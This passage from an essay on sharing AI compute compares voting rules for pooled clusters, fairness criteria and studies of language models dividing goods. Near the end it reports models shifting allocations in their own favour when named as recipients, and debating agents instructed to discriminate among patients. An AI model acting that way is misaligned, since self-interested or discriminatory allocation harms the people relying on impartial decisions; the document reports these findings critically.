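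EuroHPC mostly divides computing time according to who funded the machines. It controls between 35% and 50% of the time on its machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, and the rest goes to the countries that host and co-fund them. The EU paid about 47% of the purchase cost of the first two classes of machine. Applicants from small and large countries compete for the EU's share on the same terms, and some countries outside the EU also take part. Researchers in Tunisia and Ukraine, for example, may apply for time on the older machines, according to EuroHPC JU. The organisation's governing board includes the European Commission, 38 states and three private members. In July 2026, EuroHPC JU (2026) announced that it and several of these states would also jointly buy time from a new generation of very large AI data centres.

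An older precedent is Intelsat, which ran communications satellites for its member countries from 1964 until its privatisation in 2001. The United States dominated it at first, with about 61% of the investment. Under a later agreement, in force from 1973, each member's investment share followed its share of the satellites' traffic and determined its votes on the board of governors. To protect smaller members, no governor could generally cast more than 40% of the votes, however large the investment, and nearly all the governors together could pass a measure without the votes of the largest investors. Every government also had one vote in an assembly, but the assembly had less power over how the system ran.

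Suppose five countries pay 55%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 5% of the cost of a shared cluster. The table compares four voting rules, each requiring a simple majority. Under the cap, the other four countries divide the largest contributor's excess votes.

| Rule | Can the largest contributor decide alone? | Can the other four decide without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Votes in proportion to contributions | Yes | No |
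| One vote for each country | No | Yes |
| Votes by contribution, capped at 40% | No | Yes |
| A majority of countries and of contributions | No | No |

If votes are proportional to contributions, the country that pays 55% of the cost can overrule the other four. If each country has one vote, the three smallest can direct the whole cluster after paying a quarter of its cost, and the largest may decide to build its own instead. A 40% cap on votes is a reasonable compromise, although a country that pays 55% of the cost will want something in return, such as a guaranteed number of hours. A double majority can lead to deadlock, because the largest contributor needs the support of two other countries and nothing can pass without its own. The members would then need a default, and if that is last year's allocation, whoever did well last year has little reason to negotiate.

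The members could also vote on the rules and let their researchers choose the projects, for instance through Equal Shares. A small country's researchers would then decide how to use some of the computing hours even if their government lost every vote.

Intelsat's link between use and payment is harder to copy. It worked because telephone calls earned money, so a country that used the satellites heavily could usually afford its share. A country that wants a speech model for a poor rural population may need many GPU-hours and earn nothing from them. If a pool is meant to help such countries, some members must get more compute than they pay for, and the agreement should specify how much more and for how long. Otherwise the richer members can treat each year's extra hours as a favour.

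*Compute as Power* (Connerly, 2026) describes a 2026 event at Duke University on sharing AI compute in the Global South, where the main subject was control. Speakers argued that countries that rent from foreign companies lose bargaining power over prices and access, and that researchers without affordable compute can't build or audit AI systems. Panellists thought that pooling compute could give countries more independence than renting from a large foreign cloud company. They wanted members of a pool to agree in advance on who may join, what each contributes, how to divide the hours and how to resolve disputes. Connerly warns that pooling may not reduce inequality if the largest contributors can dictate the allocation.

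Voting rules can't fully prevent a host government from cutting off its partners, because the machine has to be in some country. A host with a right like the UK's to pause projects for urgent national work could suspend its partners' research during the same emergency they need the machine for. The members could limit that right in the treaty, or spread the machines over several countries so that no single government could switch them all off. Spreading them out would make the largest training runs harder, since those work best on chips in one place.

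## Agreeing on the rule when the parties disagree about fairness

Countries that pool compute must agree on a voting rule before they can write it into a treaty. The three groups have the same problem if they still disagree about whether to aim for equal shares, the greatest total benefit or the best result for whoever is worst off. It helps to know how much is at stake before arguing about who should choose.

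### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, compare a fair division with the division that has the largest total utility. The price of fairness is the fraction of that total that the parties give up:

price = (largest total − total under the fair rule) / largest total.

Suppose the groups share 1,000 GPU-hours and score their results from 0 to 100. The language and audit groups each gain a point for every 5 hours, up to 500 hours. The health group gains a point for every 10 hours and can use all 1,000.

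| Rule | Health group | Language group | Audit group | Total score | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 0 hours, score 0 | 500 hours, score 100 | 500 hours, score 100 | 200 | 0% |
| Proportional fairness | 333 hours, score 33 | 333 hours, score 67 | 333 hours, score 67 | 167 | 17% |
| Max-min fairness | 500 hours, score 50 | 250 hours, score 50 | 250 hours, score 50 | 150 | 25% |

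Maximising the Nash product is also called proportional fairness, and here it gives everyone equal hours. In this table, max-min fairness applies to the scores, whereas a scheduler applies it to the hours.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove that, for *n* parties, the price of fairness is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* under proportional fairness and 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² under max-min fairness. With three parties, these limits are about 18% and 25%. The example reaches the max-min limit exactly. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (Cao, Ding and Granot, 2023) shows that the limit for proportional fairness is slightly too high. The true worst case under proportional fairness is one sixth (16.7%) for three parties, which the example also reaches, and 6.7% for two.

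The proofs assume that the parties can reach any mixture of two possible results, for instance by taking turns or drawing lots. Suppose two groups must choose one of three plans. The first scores 100 for one group and 1 for the other, the second does the reverse, and the third scores 2 for both. Without mixtures, max-min fairness picks the third plan, which loses 96% of the highest possible total score. If the groups can alternate between the first two plans, each averages 50.5 and the total score stays at its maximum.

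The limits also assume that every party has the same highest possible score, which is like capping every group's scale at 100. Cao and colleagues regard this as harmless when utilities only express preferences, but not when they measure an actual quantity, such as the years of life a patient gains from a transplant. The loss in total utility from a fair rule can be much larger if one party could gain far more than the others.

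It also rises with the number of parties. For a network of 100 members, the limits are 81% and 96%. The 81% limit can arise when ten members each need a tenth of the cluster and the other 90 each need all of it. Serving only the ten then gives by far the largest total.

These are worst cases, and *Asymptotic Max-Min Fair Allocation with Random Utilities* (2026) notes that the loss may be small when the parties' utilities are similar. At the 900-hour cluster, where the largest total was 170 points, the groups could take turns using blocks of hours so that each averaged about 48 points, which would reduce the total by 15%.

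The parties could also settle on something in between. A family of rules called α-fairness maximises

Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α) / (1 − α),

where a larger α gives more priority to the worst off. Setting α to 0 gives the largest total, values close to 1 give proportional fairness, and very large values approach max-min fairness. With α = 2, the health group in the table would score 41 and the others 59 each. Groups that could never agree on a principle might still haggle over a number, though their members may find it harder to see why 2 is fair than why equal shares are.

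Calling the loss a "price" assumes that the total is the standard. Someone who puts the worst off first could say that maximising the total also has a price, because the health group loses all 50 points it would have had under max-min fairness. Measuring everyone's gains and losses in a common unit doesn't settle this disagreement. Flight delays cost American airlines an estimated $10 billion in the year to September 2008, and researchers had designed schedules to minimise the total cost. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the vast majority of these proposals went unused, apparently because some airlines would have done worse than before.

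### Choosing behind a veil of ignorance

In the table, each group can pick the rule that suits it. Rawls's veil of ignorance is meant to prevent this, because representatives who don't yet know which group they will represent can't favour their own.

They could still disagree. A representative with an equal chance of belonging to each group can expect 67 points under the largest total, 56 under equal hours and 50 under max-min fairness. Harsanyi thought she should pick the highest average, so she would choose the largest total. Rawls thought she should judge each rule by the worst position she might end up in, which scores 0, 33 and 50 under the three rules, so she would choose max-min fairness. He didn't think she could treat her ignorance as a set of equal chances, especially when she might end up with a result she couldn't accept.

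Rawls's own principles put equal basic liberties first. They then require inequalities to be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society" (quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*). He meant the principles for a society's main institutions, and scholars disagree about whether those include private companies. The principles may apply to a rule for sharing most of a country's AI compute, but a rule for sharing one cluster's weekly hours may be too small a matter.

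*Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* describes the veil as hiding everyone's social status, race, abilities and psychological dispositions. For the three groups, it would also have to hide their values, because a representative who knows she cares about dying languages can still argue for a rule that favours them. But if she doesn't know what she values, she has to judge whether losing a language would be worse than losing her sight, which is the interpersonal comparison the groups couldn't agree on.

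### Experiments with the veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested the idea on 2,508 people in five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, and some positions in the group offered far more trees than others. (The other three members were computer programs, which participants learned only in the fourth study.) The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping the group. It could help the most disadvantaged players, or it could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. Some participants knew their position when they chose, and the rest chose behind the veil.

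In the first study, with 239 people, the veil multiplied the odds of choosing the principle of helping the disadvantaged by 9.3. In two larger studies, with about 890 people each, it multiplied them by 2.6 and 2.2. If half of the people who knew their position chose that principle, a multiplier of 2.6 would mean that 72% chose it behind the veil. The effect also appeared in the fourth study, even though participants knew that no other person would benefit.

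The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect. With only 235 participants, it could have missed a moderate one. But people behind the veil may think about fairness partly because a phrase like "most disadvantaged" prompts them to. If so, an operator using the veil to choose a rule would have to worry about who writes the descriptions.

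Choices to help the disadvantaged held up fairly well afterwards if participants had made them behind the veil. In the second study, participants moved to a new position and chose again, this time all knowing their position. When participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now stood to lose by it, 66% kept their principle if they had first chosen behind the veil, compared with 30% if they had known their position. The veil had no similar effect on the other principle, which only 29% of the veil group and 33% of the others kept when they stood to lose by it.

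These results seem to favour Rawls's prediction over Harsanyi's, though perhaps not for Rawls's reason. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choices accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. But people may cite fairness to justify a choice they made for other reasons.

Participants could choose only between two principles. In earlier experiments that Weidinger and colleagues cite, Norman Frohlich and his colleagues found support for a mixture that guarantees everyone a minimum and then maximises the total. With a minimum of 30 points, the health group in the table would get 300 hours and the others 350 each, for a total of 170 points. The groups may find this mixture easier to agree on than either principle alone.

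A more serious limitation is that everybody in the game wanted trees. Behind the veil, participants didn't know how well off they would be, but they never had to choose a rule for people who thought trees were worthless or sacred. The studies are decent evidence that the veil reduces self-interest when people want the same thing, but we can't infer much from them about whether it would help the health and language groups, who want different things.

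### Principles that people accept for different reasons

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, proposed choosing principles for AI this way before the experiments were run. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse, and that this doesn't require discovering the true morality first.

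People can agree on a principle without agreeing on the reasons for it, which Rawls called an overlapping consensus. All three groups might accept equal hours with a right to lend them. The health group could borrow enough for its large model, the language group could keep control over its recordings, and the audit group would be safe from an operator who dislikes its findings.

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoffrey Keeling argue that two common goals for AI systems, doing what people intend and being "helpful, honest and harmless", are incomplete because neither gives enough guidance when a system serves several parties in different settings. For example, an AI system that schedules the cluster can't give the health group 600 hours without being less helpful to someone else. Gabriel and Keeling also think both goals give too little weight to the need to justify an AI system's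 conduct to the people it affects. They propose that AI systems instead follow principles that result from fair processes and vary with the context. A related talk, *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, applies Broome's account of claims to such processes.

The demand for public justification rules out some bad reasons. An operator can't tell the language group that it gets nothing because the operator finds its project boring. But an operator could publicly defend equal hours, the largest total or max-min fairness, so the demand doesn't determine which rule to use. Gabriel argues elsewhere that when AI systems help to run a society's main institutions, they need to support citizens' rights and promote fair outcomes, with particular attention to the worst off. A person who wants the greatest total benefit might accept his process and reject that conclusion.

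### Estimating what the parties would agree to

Bringing everyone together to negotiate is slow, and an AI system may face thousands of small conflicts a day. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, suggest that the system should usually estimate what the parties would agree to instead. Contractualism is the view that people with different values should act on terms they would all agree to under suitable conditions. A "resource-rational" system puts more effort into finding those terms only when the effort is likely to be justified.

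The system has several methods to choose from. It can bring the actual parties together, as a citizens' assembly does. It can simulate a negotiation from what it knows about them, or ask what would happen if everybody acted in a certain way. It can also apply a rule or a set of weights left over from an earlier agreement, which is quick but may not suit the case. Levine and colleagues suggest choosing the method *m* that maximises

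*E*[Π Δ*u*ᵢ(*x*ₘ) − *C*(*m*, *x*ₘ)],

where *x*ₘ is the arrangement the method leads to, Π Δ*u*ᵢ is the Nash product of the parties' gains from it, and *C* is the cost of using the method.

Suppose the health and language groups need to divide some hours.

| Method | Expected Nash product | Cost | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply last year's rule | 2,400 | 50 | 2,350 |
| Simulate a negotiation | 3,000 | 400 | 2,600 |
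| Hold real talks | 3,200 | 1,500 | 1,700 |

The system would simulate a negotiation. But if the language group measures its utilities in units a tenth the size, every product becomes ten times larger while the costs stay the same. Real talks then score highest, at 32,000 − 1,500 = 30,500. Changing the units doesn't affect which option has the highest Nash product, but it can affect which option scores highest once costs are subtracted. The parties would therefore have to agree on a common scale before the system could decide how much effort to put into finding an agreement.

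The parties would also have to accept the Nash product, which is one of the rules in dispute. Levine and colleagues present it as one option and say that much of their account would work with a different aim. They also measure gains against each party's best outside option, which again favours groups with a good fallback. Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest a version centred on impartial deliberation. That would probably suit a weak group better, but it brings back the question of which rule impartial people would choose.

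The framework is most convincing for routine conflicts, such as two users' agents requesting the same time slot, where a quick, rough answer is better than a perfect one a day later. It is less convincing for setting the rule that divides a public cluster for years, because the parties can hold real talks and simulating their agreement doesn't mean they have consented.

### Who chooses the procedure

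If the groups disagree about whether to bargain, vote or choose behind a veil, they seem to need a fair procedure for deciding that, and then another for choosing that procedure. Each procedure also tends to favour somebody. In the table, a simple majority of groups would choose the largest total, and the health group would get nothing. The groups can therefore repeat their original dispute each time they have to choose a procedure.

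Unanimity would protect the health group, as long as the parties have a fallback for when they fail to agree. But all three divisions in the table are efficient, so switching from one to another makes some group worse off. Whichever division is the fallback will therefore stay in place, and the parties will argue over the fallback instead. If the fallback is an idle machine, everyone has a reason to compromise, but the language group has the strongest reason because its oldest speakers can't wait. Unanimity works better for changes that can help everyone, such as letting groups lend each other hours.

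A supermajority makes it harder for one side to impose its rule without giving every member a veto. In the network of 60 health members and 40 language members, the health members would need at least seven language members' votes to reach two thirds. But if changing the rule later also takes two thirds, a rule that turns out badly for the language members could be very hard to remove.

The groups could also use each rule in turn. If each of the three applied for one month in three, the health group would average 28 points and the others 72 each, for a total of 172. Bertsimas and colleagues observe that the average of the three divisions always scores at least a third of the best possible score under each rule, although in other problems it may be inefficient. Rotation is attractive because no group has to concede that another's idea of fairness is correct. However, someone still has to choose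 the rules, and a group could gain by getting a slight variant of its favourite added.

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. If the rule lapses after a year unless the groups renew it, the losers have less to fear from accepting it. A longer term puts the groups behind something like a real veil of ignorance, because nobody knows which groups will need large blocks of hours in ten years, whereas everyone can work out who gains from a rule for next month. The groups could get both advantages by adopting a long-term rule with a review every few years, at which a supermajority could change it.

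None of this shows that any procedure is fair beyond dispute, but in practice the parties may not need one that is. They can stop searching for a prior procedure once they reach one they all accept, even if nobody can prove they were right to accept it. Groups that disagree bitterly about compute hours may all agree to draw lots to decide who makes the first proposal. If they agree on nothing, the operator has to choose, and it can at least publish its reasons and set a date to reconsider them.

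### Asking a language model to divide

To end these arguments, an operator might hand the decision to an AI system with no stake in it. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked four models from 2024 for the fairest division of goods in ten problems that human subjects had answered in a 2007 study. They asked each model 100 times per problem.

In one problem, three people share three goods and 5 units of money. The table shows how much each person values each good.

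| Person | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Second | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Third | 50 | 5 | 45 |

Suppose the first person gets A, the second B and the third C. Giving the money to the second person brings everyone to 45. The third person would still rather have A, which is worth 50 to her, so this division is equal but not envy-free. Giving the money to the third person instead removes the envy and leaves the three with 45, 40 and 50. Of the human subjects, 55% chose the equal division and 13% the envy-free one. GPT-4o gave the equal division in 8% of its answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 in none.

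The pattern was similar without money. In a problem where 33% of people chose an exactly equal division, GPT-4o chose it once in 100 attempts and the other models never did. But when Hosseini and Khanna asked the models to pick from a short list of divisions, GPT-4o chose the equal one more than 60% of the time in each of five problems, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so more than 70% of the time in four of the five. The other two models almost never picked it. So whether GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared to favor equality depended on how the researchers asked.

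Part of the reason is that these models often failed to find the equal division. They tended to hand out goods one at a time, each to whoever valued it most, and sometimes compared numbers wrongly. Their answers also changed with the wording of the question and the order of the names. Newer models may well make fewer of these mistakes, but better arithmetic wouldn't settle whether to prefer equal satisfaction or no envy, and the human subjects disagreed about that too. The study also gave the models everyone's values in the same units, and a cluster operator doesn't have that information.

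The models weren't reliably impartial either. When Hosseini and Khanna told a model that it was one of the recipients, its answers changed, sometimes in its own favour and sometimes against it, while the human subjects' answers did not change significantly. An operator would have reason to worry if the model dividing the chips came from a company that also wanted them.

### Letting AI agents argue it out

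Two agents with different principles might correct each other's faults. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of agents debate how a hospital should divide intensive-care beds, ventilators, medicines, nursing hours and surgery slots among eight patients. The agents ran on two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. One agent received texts on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawls's theory. Its opponent had either no framework or instructions to discriminate by traits such as age, race and sex. Combining 50 sets of patients, six frameworks and two kinds of opponent gave 600 debates of three rounds each.

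For each debate, the researchers measured what fraction of the worst-served patient's needs each agent's final proposal met. When the first agent followed Rawls and its opponent had no framework, the first agent's proposals averaged 0.67 and its opponent's averaged 0.37. Against the discriminating opponent, the averages were 0.59 and 0.06. So the first agent mostly held to its position, but after three rounds the discriminating opponent still proposed leaving some patients with almost nothing.

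Chaki and colleagues conclude that two agents can reach a fair outcome through debate even when neither would reach one alone, and they cite Arrow's theorem as a reason no debate can guarantee this. Their main results only weakly support the first claim. They score the two agents' final proposals separately, so a hospital would still need a rule for choosing between them. They also count a need as met if the patient gets any amount of what she needs, so one hour of nursing scores the same as twenty.

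Giving an agent a framework didn't reliably make it pursue that framework's goal. The utilitarian agent was supposed to maximise expected survival but scored 5.17 on that measure, while an agent told to give extra weight to disadvantaged patients scored 5.54. That second agent also did more for the worst-served patient than the Rawlsian agent did. So each of the three groups could instruct an agent to defend its view of fairness and find that the agent argued for something else.

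Even if agents followed their instructions, they might be as unevenly matched as agents bidding in an auction. Tomašev and colleagues expect that agents may one day negotiate far faster than people can follow, which could widen the resulting inequalities between their users.

AI systems could more safely help with the work that comes before the groups choose a rule. A model can calculate what each group would receive under every rule on the list, look for trades that would leave all of them better off, and flag a proposed rule that would give the health group nothing. The groups can check those calculations themselves before they decide.
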